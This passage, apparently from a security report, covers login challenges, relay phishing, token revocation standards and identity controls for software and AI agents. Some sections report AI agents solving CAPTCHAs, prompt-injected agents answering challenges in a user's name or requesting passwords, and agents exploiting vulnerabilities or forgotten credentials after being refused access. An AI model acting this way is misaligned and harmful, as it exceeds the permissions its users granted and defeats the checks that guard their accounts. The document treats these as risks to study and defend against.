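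Knowledge questions stopped phishers when victims could not remember the answer. People readily typed their phone number and usual location into fake login pages, so phishers who tried to answer questions about those details were wrong only 8% of the time. They were wrong 78% of the time on security questions, probably because the victims had forgotten the answers too. The 93% in the table is less impressive because the same question also turned away most account owners.

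The study counted an attack as stopped whenever the attacker did not pass a challenge, even if he gave up or asked for another one. Phishers skipped 45% of phone prompts and 38% of text codes, so the figures for single challenges do not measure how many accounts stayed safe. The study therefore also measured whether a hijacker ever got in, including on accounts that never received a challenge. By this measure, Google's system blocked 92% of attacks that began with phishing and over 99.99% of bot attacks. Targeted attackers were more persistent, and the successful ones faced up to nine challenges.

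Doerfler and colleagues list several limits. Their samples cover only attackers Google already had intelligence on. Some bots may have been checking whether a password worked, with no intention of answering a challenge, so the 100% figures may overstate the protection. The researchers could not choose which challenge an attacker received, and some samples were tiny. Security keys stopped every attack in the study, but the margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points, and only two targeted attacks faced a key. Even the 90% and 76% figures for targeted attacks have margins of nine and six points.

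The phishing figures also call for caution because they describe attackers who had not hidden their location. Every challenge in that sample appeared because the login came from a country new to the account. Google engineer Milka (2018) was already warning in *Anatomy of Account Takeover* that attackers had begun to collect both the data used in risk scores and the answers to challenges.

### How often the owners got through

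In the experiment on familiar devices, between 13% and 64% of people passed, depending on the challenge. These rates are lower than they would be in practice, since people could reach their accounts without passing. But the rates were not much higher on unfamiliar devices, where people did have to pass.

Few people failed by giving a wrong answer. On familiar devices, 98% of those who entered a text code got it right, and 93% of those who responded to the phone prompt confirmed it. Most of the others who failed gave up or looked for a different challenge. The researchers suspect that many did not have their phone within reach.

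In a month of Google logins, 47.8% of challenged sign-ins succeeded in the same session. The study's best-known figure, that 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in, is the remainder. The true share of owners who failed is lower, because some of the failed attempts must have been by hijackers. Within a week, 97.3% of challenged users had reached their accounts, compared with 95.8% of people who needed only a password.

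Doerfler and colleagues conclude that challenges cause about as much lasting trouble as passwords do. This is reasonable for a mailbox that someone can open the next morning from her usual laptop, but a week without access can mean a missed flight if the account holds a boarding pass. Because so many owners fail at the first attempt, a failed challenge is also weak evidence of an attack, which matters when a service sets its thresholds.

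### Fake sites that relay the code

Since 2018, criminals have sold code relaying as a service. The victim opens a fake login page that passes everything she types to the real service as she types it. When the real service asks for a code, the fake page asks her for it and passes it on. The service then issues a session token, which the attacker keeps. Security companies call this *adversary-in-the-middle* phishing. Doerfler and colleagues suspected that phishers had used it in the few cases where they passed device-based challenges.

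Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes one such service, which appeared in August 2023 and let criminals with little skill run these attacks. It defeated text codes, app codes and push notifications. Campaigns using it sent tens of millions of messages a month and reached more than 500,000 organisations. Changing the password afterwards did not help unless someone also revoked the stolen session. Microsoft, Europol and other companies have since disrupted the service.

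Before that, Microsoft had already counted 54% fewer Tycoon2FA messages in January 2026 than in December 2025, though part of the drop may have been seasonal. Relay phishing continued. In April 2026, attackers used fake notices about staff conduct to lead people to a relayed login page, according to Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026). Expert Insights' *Microsoft Flags Code-of-Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting 35,000 Users Across 26 Countries* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted more than 13,000 organisations within three days. These figures cover everyone targeted, and presumably far fewer people entered a code.

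Most attacks on accounts are far cruder. According to the security company SOCRadar's summary of Microsoft data from early 2025, over 97% of identity attacks were attempts to guess passwords. Relay phishing, token theft and a few related techniques made up less than 3%. Microsoft (2025) claims in its *Digital Defense Report* that multifactor authentication blocks more than 99% of attempts, even when the attacker has the right password.

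The 99% figure is a vendor's round number, but even if it is right, relay phishing can still be a serious problem. Guessing programs make enormous numbers of attempts and almost all fail, whereas a relay attack may need to fool only one person once. An ordinary code is therefore still useful against most attacks, but offers little protection against an attacker who has set up a relay.

### Tired users, stolen numbers and faked faces

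Phone prompts did best among the common challenges in Google's study, but attackers who have the password can exploit them by triggering one after another until the owner approves one to make them stop. In response, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used its 2025 standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4), to change how prompts must work. The chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* rules out prompts that ask people only to compare two codes and approve, because many approve without comparing.

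NIST now requires the user to transfer a secret from one device to the other, for example by reading a number on the login page and typing it into the phone. Picking the number from a short list is not enough, since a user could guess. NIST also recommends a limit on how many prompts a service sends between successful logins. The prompt in Google's study, on which the owner only clicked "Yes", would not meet the new requirement. But typing in a number does not stop a relay, because the fake page can show the victim the number from the real one, as Tycoon2FA's pages did.

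Among Google's two-factor users, 88.2% of challenged sign-ins succeeded in the same session, against 47.8% for ordinary login challenges. Doerfler and colleagues attribute much of the difference to education and habit. People who often see a challenge know what to do and keep a phone nearby, but the same familiarity may lead them to respond without thinking. Doerfler and colleagues cite an experiment by Siadati and colleagues in which half of the participants gave away a text code when tricked. With a better-worded warning in the message, only 8% did.

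That result supports using clear warnings, but they may lose their effect if they arrive with every code. This risk should be greatest on services that challenge users often, as Telenor would have had to do to block nearly all targeted attackers.

Text codes are also vulnerable to a *SIM swap*, in which an attacker persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card he controls and then receives the victim's codes. NIST classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", the only method with that status. A service may still use them, but it must warn users, offer an unrestricted alternative and plan for when NIST stops accepting them. Before sending a code, it should also check for warning signs such as a recent SIM change or a move to another carrier.

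Attackers may fake a voice or face to pass a biometric login challenge. NIST bans voice comparison. It allows face recognition only together with a physical device, and the system must be able to detect *presentation attacks*, in which someone holds a photograph, mask or screen up to the camera. In tests, it should accept fewer than 7% of these attacks. An attacker may also bypass the camera and feed a forged video into the software, so NIST recommends checking that the sensor and device are genuine. It prefers the comparison to happen on the user's own device, because a central system exposes many people to the same attack.

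### How many guesses to allow

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a service that allowed unlimited attempts would eventually let a guessing program in. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures for each method on an account, after which the service must disable that method until the owner registers it again. A hundred guesses at a fixed six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Requesting a new code does not reset the count, but a successful login should.

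NIST chose a limit of 100 failed attempts as a compromise between the chance of a lucky guess and the trouble of account recovery. Services may set a lower limit, but a low limit makes it easier for an attacker to lock out the owner by entering wrong codes on purpose.

The guidelines suggest several ways to make that harder. The service can require a test for bots before each attempt, or add waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as the account approaches its limit. It can also use the risk signals described earlier, so that failures from an unfamiliar network count differently from failures on the owner's usual one. This is a very simple form of graduated friction, which barely delays an owner who makes a few mistakes but soon keeps a guessing program waiting most of the time.

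### CAPTCHAs and AI solvers

Software was good at CAPTCHAs before general-purpose AI agents could use a browser. Searles and Tsudik (2023), in *Observing CAPTCHAS “in the Wild”*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with those of published bot attacks. People were right 50–85% of the time and bots 85–100%, and the bots were usually faster. The bot results come from separate papers on particular types of puzzle, so they do not show that one program could solve them all. Some bot operators pay people to solve the puzzles instead.

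*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested general-purpose agents on twenty modern types of CAPTCHA, on which people succeeded 93.3% of the time. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the best agents managed only about 40%. It also presents a model trained specially for the task, which solved 71.0% of a set of real-world CAPTCHAs.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of interactive puzzle, including sliders, jigsaws and icons to click in order. By June 2026, the strongest general agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had solved 90.0% of the puzzles on a clean page and 79.2% on a cluttered one. It solved 62.0% on harder versions of five of the puzzles.

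Song and colleagues then counted an agent's correct answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it looked plausible and followed the rules of the puzzle. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 45.0%. The difference was clearest on the slider puzzle, where Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always put the slider in the right place but passed only 10% of the time when the drag itself had to look right.

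Song and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet reliably replace people on protected sites. But if each attempt is independent, an agent that passes 45% of the time needs little more than two attempts on average, so the check helps only if the service also counts failures. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. But commercial bot detection uses signals that the benchmark does not reproduce, so success rates on live sites could be lower.

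A CAPTCHA can still slow down a crude bot. But solving one does not show any connection to the account, so it should do little to reduce suspicion of a login that already has the right password.

### Why passkeys resist relaying

Passkeys and security keys defeat the relay because the user has no code to give away. When someone creates a passkey for a website, her device generates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays with her device or passkey provider. At each login, the site sends a random value, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

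*WebAuthn*, the web standard behind passkeys, protects against fake sites by having the device choose the key according to the domain name that the browser has verified. A fake site has a different domain name from the real one, so even if the user cannot tell them apart, the device finds no key for the fake site and produces nothing that the attacker could relay.

NIST calls this *verifier name binding*. It defines phishing resistance as protection that does not rely on the user's vigilance. A code that the user types by hand cannot qualify, because nothing ties it to the session she meant it for. NIST also recognises *channel binding*, used by government smart cards, in which the device signs an identifier of the encrypted connection. This works even against an attacker who has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real site's name, which NIST considers an advantage over WebAuthn.

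NIST's guidelines have three levels of assurance. At the middle level a service must offer a phishing-resistant option, and at the highest level it must require one. Passkeys that the user can copy between devices are acceptable only at the lower two levels. Copying is convenient when a phone breaks, but it makes the passkeys only as safe as the cloud account that stores them.

A passkey also protects only the login. Malware on the user's computer can copy the session token after she signs in, and the defence against that is to restrict the session itself.

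### Recovery as a way round

An attacker can bypass a passkey if the account also accepts something weaker. Wang, Arora and Reiter examined 50 major websites between August and October 2024 for *The 2FA Illusion* (2025). They created accounts or used their own, turned on two-factor authentication where they could, and then pretended to have forgotten their passwords. None of the sites relied solely on passkeys, so an attacker can use a fake page to collect the victim's password and a code instead.

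Wang and colleagues wrote each site's rules for logging in and resetting passwords as logical expressions, then combined and simplified them. Suppose a site requires a password and a texted code to log in, but lets users reset the password with a texted code alone. Anyone who controls the phone number, for example after a SIM swap, can set a new password and receive the login code, so the phone number alone is enough to open the account.

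Of the 33 sites that supported two-factor authentication, 21 (63.6%) let users reset the password with a single factor even when two-factor authentication was on. At 18 of those 21, access to the user's email was enough. Such a reset removes the password as an obstacle, though the attacker may still need a different second factor to open the account. Of the 50 sites, 49 allowed accounts without two-factor authentication, and at 44 sites control of the user's email was enough to get into such an account.

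These figures may understate some sites' security. Wang and colleagues left out risk-based authentication because they could not see how sites configured it, so a site might require more proof from a stranger than it required from them. They cite a study in which Amft and colleagues simulated lockouts on 71 live accounts and recovered about half using only the registered email address.

NIST's rules forbid sending authentication codes by email, except for account recovery. This gap is hard to close because people who have lost a phone and forgotten a password need some way back in, and email may be their only option.

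In 2018, Google accepted weaker proofs of identity during account recovery but asked for several in succession, and it refused attempts from devices and networks it considered high-risk. Even so, only 22% of owners passed a security question, and 13% could give the date they had created the account. Doerfler and colleagues found that 93.8% of users in recovery got in within a week, the lowest rate of any group they measured.

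### People who fail without being attackers

People probably fail these challenges most often because they don't have their phone with them. Even two-factor users, who know they will need a device, passed only 76% of phone prompts and 82% of text codes. Doerfler and colleagues estimate that at least a quarter of users will fail such challenges because they lack access to a device, however familiar the challenges become. Some people have no phone of their own. NIST asks public services to let several people register the same device, such as a family phone, and to offer an alternative where mobile coverage is poor.

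Travellers, whose logins already tend to score as riskier, are also less able to pass a challenge. A traveller using a local SIM card may not receive a text sent to her usual number. Google's figure of 97.3% depends on people returning to a familiar device or network within a week, which someone on a long trip cannot do.

Users of privacy networks have a related problem. Tor, for example, hides where traffic came from by passing it through several volunteers' computers, called relays. A login can therefore seem to come from a different country each time, and from an address shared with many strangers, some of them abusive. A user asked where she last logged in might fail even this easy challenge by truthfully naming her own city, when the service has recorded the location of a relay abroad. If the service asks for a phone number instead, she can pass only by giving up some of her anonymity.

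CAPTCHAs are slow even for people who can solve them. In the study by Searles and Tsudik, one popular system's image puzzles took 18 to 32 seconds, and younger participants were faster on nearly every type of CAPTCHA. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started the task gave up before finishing, even though they were being paid. Those who had to solve CAPTCHAs while creating an account were more than twice as likely to give up as those who had agreed only to solve puzzles. Paid participants are not typical web users, and some may have left for other reasons, but a business loses a sale when a real customer gives up.

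Login challenges can lock disabled people out completely. A picture puzzle is impossible for someone who cannot see it, and moving a slider takes a steady hand. NIST requires services that use biometrics to offer an alternative, which helps people whose face or fingerprints a sensor reads badly.

Checking how a puzzle was solved worked best against AI agents in tests by Song and colleagues, but it could also lock out more legitimate users. If a person has a tremor, or steers the pointer with a keyboard or an eye tracker, the software may classify their pointer movements as no more human than an agent's.

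## Restricting a session already under way, including those of software agents

The challenges described so far take place at login, so they do not stop an attacker who already has a valid session token, whether he relayed the victim's login through a fake page or copied the token from her computer. His requests look like part of the session she opened. To stop him, the defence has to ask for proof of identity again, reduce what the session can reach, or end it. This is difficult because the application may never check with the service that issued the token.

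### Why a token can outlive its account

Many cloud services rely on OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving programs limited access to a user's data. After a login, the sign-in service issues two kinds of session token. The client (the user's browser or app) sends the *access token* with every request. When that token expires, the client uses the *refresh token* to get another without interrupting the user. In Microsoft's Entra ID, an access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes and a refresh token 14 days or more (Mohammad, 2024, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*).

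An access token is often a signed statement of who the user is, what she may do and when the token expires. The application can check the signature and expiry time by itself, which is fast and works even if the sign-in service is down. But disabling the account changes neither, so although the sign-in service can refuse to renew the token, the application will usually accept it until it expires. For example, Azure DevOps, where software teams keep their code, may take up to an hour to detect that an account has been deleted, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for the service.

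OAuth has older remedies for this. With *introspection*, the application checks with the sign-in service whether a token is still active, but the result is only certain to be current if it checks on every request. A client can also report that it has finished with a token, which helps when someone logs out but not when a thief has a copy. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made applications slower and less reliable without removing the risk. Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* points out that an organisation can still be harmed within a short window.

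### Asking for proof in the middle of a session

An application may accept a session for reading a payslip but not for changing the bank account that receives the salary. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), an internet standard also known as RFC 9470, defines how the application can ask for stronger or more recent authentication. The application refuses the request and specifies what it requires. The client sends the user back to the sign-in service with those requirements, the user authenticates, and the client repeats its request with a new token.

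In an invented example, an employee signed in this morning with a password and a text code. When she tries to change her bank details, the payroll application refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  acr_values="passkey", max_age="300"
```

The `acr_values` field names the kind of authentication that the application will accept, using a label agreed with the sign-in service. The `max_age` field requires her to have authenticated within the last 300 seconds. Her browser takes both values to the sign-in service:

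```
GET /authorize?response_type=code&client_id=payroll
  &scope=bank-details&acr_values=passkey&max_age=300
```

She uses her passkey, and the sign-in service issues an access token that records the method and the time. The payroll application checks both and accepts the change.

A thief with a copy of her morning token would get the same refusal and would need her passkey to continue. Renewing the token would not help him, because renewal does not change the recorded time of the user's last authentication. But if the application had asked only for a recent login and accepted a text code, he could have relayed that code through a fake page, as he did the first one. Malware on her own computer is harder to defeat, since it can wait until she passes the challenge and then copy the new token.

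The standard lets the application decide when a request needs stronger proof, and the application could use the risk scores described earlier to make that decision. The standard also allows requirements that a user cannot meet, such as a passkey she has never registered. The sign-in service should then return an error instead of another weak token. This keeps the client from retrying in a loop, but the user still cannot do her work.

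Bertocci and Campbell warn that attackers could exploit the challenges in two ways. If an application demands stronger proof from some users than from others, the difference can reveal who has high privileges and is worth phishing. A malicious application could also trigger challenges on purpose, and users who get used to them may approve the next one without reading it, as they do with repeated phone prompts.

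### Telling applications that something has changed

An application needs a reason to challenge a session, but the evidence is often held by other systems. For example, the sign-in service records password resets, and the company's device management software records that a laptop is infected. Microsoft's *continuous access evaluation* (CAE) sends this kind of information to applications during a session. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates its preview to October 2020 and its general release to January 2022.

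Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Entra ID lists five events that services such as Exchange Online can subscribe to: a user's account is disabled or deleted, their password is changed, multifactor authentication is turned on for them, all their refresh tokens are revoked, or Microsoft's risk engine rates them as high risk. The last event allows a risk rating to interrupt a session without human involvement.

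When an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens, Entra ID sends the event to Exchange. The next time the user's client presents its access token, Exchange rejects it, even though the token has not expired, and returns a *claim challenge*. A client that can process the challenge discards its stored token and returns to Entra ID, which prompts the user to sign in again. Clients that do not support continuous access evaluation (CAE) still receive ordinary one-hour tokens.

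Applications can also enforce some access policies themselves, mainly those that limit logins to certain network addresses. A stolen token then stops working as soon as the thief uses it from outside the permitted range. The table lists the delays Microsoft documents.

| Change | Time before services act on it |
|---|---|
| One of the five events | Minutes, up to 15 |
| User moves outside the permitted network addresses | Immediate |
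| Administrator changes an access policy or a group's members | Up to a day, or two hours in some cases |
| Administrator re-enables an account just after disabling it | About 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams, 35–40 for Exchange |

Fifteen minutes is much better than an hour but still slow against the fastest attackers. The intruders at the internet service provider described earlier were querying subscriber records within seven minutes. As the last row shows, an employee whose account the defence disabled by mistake may wait another 40 minutes for her email after someone corrects the error. An administrator who changes a group's membership to cut off a suspect should also revoke the session, or the change may not take effect until the next day.

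Coverage also has gaps. Guest accounts do not get immediate enforcement, and someone editing a document with others may keep access to it after a policy change until she closes it. If a user reaches Entra ID from a permitted IP address but reaches the application from a different one, Entra ID treats the mismatch as a result of the company's network routing her traffic along two paths, and issues a one-hour token that suspends the application's address check. This exception keeps employees on complicated networks from being locked out, and administrators with simpler networks can turn it off.

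Because these events can end a session when necessary, Microsoft lets access tokens in CAE sessions last up to 28 hours. It argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) questions whether longer lifetimes are a good thing. They are a weakness when an application does not act on an event. SharePoint, for instance, supports CAE but not the event for high user risk. If the risk engine flags a user and nobody resets her password or revokes her session, a thief could apparently keep reading her files with a token that lasts more than a day, which is less safe than the old one-hour token.

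### Signals between companies

Microsoft's system mostly connects Microsoft's own products, but an organisation's staff may use software from dozens of companies. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, approved a common way to send such events. It did so because services that let people in through another company's login had no way of receiving security updates afterwards, although sessions often last days or weeks (OpenID Foundation, 2025).

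The Shared Signals Framework defines how a *transmitter* delivers events to a *receiver*. A companion specification, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP), defines eight types of session event (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025). One is sent when a session is revoked, another when a device stops complying with company policy, and another when a risk level moves between low, medium and high. Each message identifies the user, device or session concerned. It can also include a technical reason for administrators and a plain one for the user, such as a note that she has left the trusted network, which could save a call to the help desk.

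Any of the cooperating companies can be the transmitter. For example, a device management service might send a file-sharing service and a payroll service an event reporting that a laptop is infected. The file-sharing service could end the session while the payroll service asks for a passkey. CAEP does not require either service to act. If the payroll service ignores the event, the attacker keeps his session there until the token expires or, if the service maintains its own session, until that session ends. The transmitter may not find out, because an acknowledgement confirms only that the event arrived.

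This freedom is justified because companies may define "high" and "medium" differently, and one faulty transmitter could lock out thousands of people if a receiver obeyed every event. But to judge its protection, an organisation has to revoke a test user's session and see which applications still let her in, rather than count the services that accept events.

Adoption in 2026 is uneven. The OpenID Foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that use the protocols, but gives no figure for how many services restrict a session in response. Its rules for making different companies' products work together have also been delayed. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), a public review of the rules began in July, but in September the working group decided that the draft needed changes.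 The revised draft would then go through a 15-day internal review and another 60 days of public comment.

Even within Microsoft, support has spread slowly. Microsoft (2025) announced CAE for the web version of Azure DevOps in August 2025, more than three years after CAE's general release. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page lists the Dataverse database as the only component that supports CAE in Power Platform, the company's set of tools for building business applications.

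### Tying a token to a device

Most of these delays would matter less if a thief couldn't use a stolen token. An ordinary access token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who presents it. A *device-bound* token works only with a private key that stays on the user's device.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another internet standard from 2023, is one way to do this. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the sign-in service ties the token to the public one. With each request, the client sends the token and a fresh signature made with the private key. The application checks that the signature matches the key named in the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file or copies it to another computer cannot produce the signature.

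Entra ID has a related control called token protection. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, it makes clients use device-bound tokens so that attackers cannot use a stolen refresh token to get new access tokens. The refresh token is the more valuable one to protect because it lasts for weeks.

Binding a token to a key does not help if malware runs on the victim's device, since the malware can use the device to sign its requests. It may not stop relay phishing either, because the attacker's machine is the client that connects to the real service, and the service could bind the token to a key the attacker controls. To prevent this, the service has to accept only devices the organisation has already registered, or require a passkey, which the fake site cannot relay.

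In December 2025, NIST published draft guidance for US agencies, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* reports that the draft describes weak protection, validation and revocation of tokens as a serious and continuing risk.

### Accounts with nobody behind them

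Programs cannot answer challenges meant for people, so the exchange in RFC 9470 does not work for a nightly backup job or an AI agent processing invoices while its owner sleeps. The defence can instead refer the request to the account's owner, narrow the program's permissions, slow the program down or revoke its credentials.

An OpenID standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a program request its owner's approval. The program sends a request directly to the sign-in service, naming the person who should approve it. The service returns a reference number with an expiry time and contacts that person on her phone, where she authenticates and approves or refuses. The program checks for the result at intervals or waits for a notification, and it receives a token only if she approves. Because the program never handles her proof of identity, an attacker who controls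 it cannot approve his own request.

This protection depends on the owner's answer. A message that reads "Invoice agent requests access" gives her little to judge by. SpruceID, an identity company that commented on NIST's plans, proposes that an agent's request for more permissions should make sense on its own, so that someone can review it later without knowing the context. The owner may also be asleep, so an unanswered request should expire without granting access. This stops an intruder but also holds up a legitimate job until morning. If an account's recorded owner has left the company, there is nobody to ask.

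Narrowing permissions is less disruptive because the program can continue part of its work. One of CAEP's events signals that the details in a token have changed, and the specification's example gives a user a new role called "ro-admin", presumably a read-only administrator. The standard covers "human or robotic users", so a transmitter could send the same event about an agent. An invoice agent that began behaving oddly could then still read invoices but not pay them.

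Such limits are easier to choose for a backup job, which does the same thing every night, than for an agent that plans its own route to a goal. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, warns that agents may try several paths unpredictably, and may even exploit a vulnerability or use a forgotten credential to get more access. An agent that is refused access might therefore start behaving more like an intruder, even though nobody has hijacked it. If the defence responds to each new attempt with a heavier restriction, it could shut down an uncompromised agent for behaviour that the first refusal provoked. That behaviour would still be dangerous, but the operator should respond by correcting the agent's instructions or permissions, not by hunting for an attacker.

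Slowing the program limits the damage while the owner decides. Revoking its credentials is the most reliable way to stop it, but the defence has to revoke the right one. In the GitHub intrusion described earlier, the attacker's agent had an application's secret. If the defenders had revoked only the agent's access token, it could have used the secret to request another. They would have had to disable the secret itself, which would also have stopped the real application until someone gave it a new one.

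Short-lived credentials make that choice easier. If a system issues a new credential for each task, the defence can refuse the next credential and block only that task. *Back to the Future* notes that organisations often give temporary agents permanent keys instead, sometimes stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends tokens that expire quickly, carry narrow permissions and work with only one service, all of which existing standards support.

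### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST began a project on these questions in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would show how companies can identify agents, limit what they may do, link them to the people they act for and record their actions. It would use existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. It covers agents inside a company and leaves agents from outside for later.

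The paper's open questions are its most relevant part for graduated friction. Booth and colleagues ask how to revoke an agent's keys, whether permissions can change when an agent gains a new tool, how to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's so that the person can approve its actions. Without answers, a defence cannot narrow an agent's access or find its owner. One of the proposed test cases is an agent that analyses security data and takes action itself, so the defenders' own agents would need the same controls.

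*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration of the technology. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, lists it as soliciting comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI".) The centre has published a summary of the responses and plans to release more material gradually. Companies deploying agents in 2026 therefore have standards for the individual parts but no finished NIST guide to combining them.

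### When the agent can answer for its user

Many agents do not have an identity of their own. *Back to the Future*, a post that Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* dates to 27 August 2026, reports that people commonly gave agents their personal or company credentials. Some run an agent on their own computer, under their own account, because it is convenient. The services such an agent uses may be unable to distinguish it from its user.

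A software agent running on a user's laptop undermines both the risk score that triggers a login challenge and the challenge itself. The agent uses her network, browser and device, so its risk score will probably be low. If the service challenges it anyway, the agent may be able to read the code in her email or copy it from an app on the same computer. The service then records that she has proved her identity, even though she may not have known about the challenge.

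An attacker can exploit this without stealing anything, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads (*prompt injection*). If the agent follows them, it acts with the user's permissions and can answer challenges in her name. Cancelling the session would not be enough, because the agent could sign in again with her password. The defence would have to change her credentials and keep the new ones from the agent, which would also interrupt her work.

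A method that requires a physical action, such as touching a security key or fingerprint sensor, gives better protection because even an agent that can read email cannot perform it. The agent can still ask its user to do it, and she may comply if she believes her task requires it. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, has a feature called *elicitation* for asking users for more information. This is useful when a task is unclear, but an agent could also use it to request a password. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a hijacked agent could ignore it.

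NIST prefers to give the agent its own identity and credentials, with permissions that the user has delegated. A service could then identify the agent as acting for the user and send the challenge to the user's phone, for example through CIBA, instead of to the agent. It could also revoke the agent's access without locking the user out. Biometric Update's *With the US all in on AI, buzz on AI agents* reports similar advice in an OpenID paper, which adds that an agent may alternate between working independently and acting for a user. A service would need to determine which applies before choosing where to send a challenge.

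Companies can impose this on agents they run themselves, but a shop or a bank cannot control which agent a customer uses. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to their users, work that NIST describes as early-stage. Until such credentials are common, a shop that blocks every suspected agent will turn away customers who asked one to buy something. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

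An agent can generate far more requests than a person would. If every doubtful one goes to the user, someone who has approved twenty in an hour is unlikely to study the next. NIST compares this to attacks that flood people with login prompts until they accept one. It suggests approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy, in which the user agrees to a set of actions in advance and the agent asks again only when it needs to depart from them. A service could reserve its challenges for those departures if the plan is specific enough for the service to recognise them.

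## The steps from slowing an account to isolating a machine

Some intruders pass every login challenge, and others act through programs that can't be given one. If their activity still looks suspicious, the defence can restrict what they do next. The table lists the usual steps, roughly in order of how much legitimate work they disrupt.

| Step | What it stops | What an attacker can still do | Who is affected | How it is undone |
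|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login challenge | Someone who has only the password | Relay the code, or use a session that is already open | One user, for seconds if she has her phone | She passes |
| Rate limit or delay | Bulk copying, password guessing | Continue slowly, or take a few valuable files | One user or program, sometimes everyone on a shared address | It expires, or behaviour returns to normal |
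| Read-only or narrowed access | Payments, deletions, access to new data | Read and copy whatever remains open | One user or program, for part of its work | The service restores the permissions |
| Session revocation | Use of a stolen token, once applications act on it | Sign in again with a password or secret | One user, on all her devices | She signs in again |
| Password reset | Reuse of a stolen password | Use an open session, or a login method he has added | One user, and any program that uses her password | She sets a new password |
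| Account suspension | All new logins to the account | Use other accounts, or malware already running | One user, for everything the account opens | An administrator re-enables the account |
| Machine isolation | Remote control, theft of data over the network, movement to other machines | Damage files on the machine, or use stolen credentials elsewhere | Everyone who relies on the machine | An analyst or a timer reconnects it |
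| Network-segment shutdown | Spread to the rest of the network | Attack machines inside the segment, or cloud accounts | Everyone and everything in the segment | Staff reconnect the segment and restart its services |

An action's *blast radius* is the number of users, machines or services it can affect. This matters as much as a step's position in the table, because isolating one laptop may disturb fewer people than slowing a shared office connection.

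A defence can skip steps. Malware that copies stored passwords justifies isolating the machine immediately, as Hutchins recommends. A defence can also combine steps, because some restrict an account and others restrict a machine. An attacker with malware on a user's laptop can still access the laptop after the defence suspends her account, and an attacker with her password can log in from another device after the defence isolates the laptop.

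### Delay that grows with suspicion

Most of these steps are either on or off, but a delay can be of any length. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) used this to build a defence that tightened gradually. Commercial products could already end connections and block whole networks, but customers could not use these responses widely because a mistake might cut off a legitimate user's computer. Somayaji and Forrest thought false positives were unavoidable, since people keep installing software and changing how they work, so they wanted a response small enough that a mistake would hardly matter.

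Their prototype, pH, ran inside the Linux operating system and watched *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. For each program, pH recorded which calls normally came shortly before which others, within a window of six. If a call followed another in a way that the record did not contain, pH counted it as an anomaly. It then delayed the program's calls by

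$$\text{delay} = 2^{n} \times f$$

where *n* is the number of anomalies among the program's last 128 calls and *f* is a constant that the administrator chooses. With no recent anomalies, there was no delay.

In the tests *f* was 0.04 seconds, so one recent anomaly delayed each call by 0.08 seconds and four delayed it by 0.64 seconds. By the same rule, ten anomalies would delay each call by 41 seconds and eighteen by nearly three hours. A user would barely notice the shortest delays, but the longest cause network connections to time out, which in effect ends the program.

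Somayaji and Forrest tried pH against three attacks that gave an intruder full control of the machine:

- The first used a hidden master password in a remote-login program. It caused five anomalies, and the delays slowed the intruder's connection but did not keep him out.
- The second exploited a memory error in the same program and caused four. The intruder got a command line, but every command suffered the 0.64-second delay. The command-line program's behaviour was too varied for pH to establish a normal record, so the delay never wore off.
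- The third exploited a flaw in Linux through a mail program, and one process alone produced 47 anomalies. The resulting delays lasted at least two hours and effectively stopped the attack.

pH had another response, which was to stop an anomalous process from starting a new program. This blocked the first two attacks completely but had no effect on the third, which never needed to start a program in that way. So neither response was enough for all three, and the delay worked best against the attack that behaved most strangely. Three attacks are a demonstration and cannot give a detection rate.

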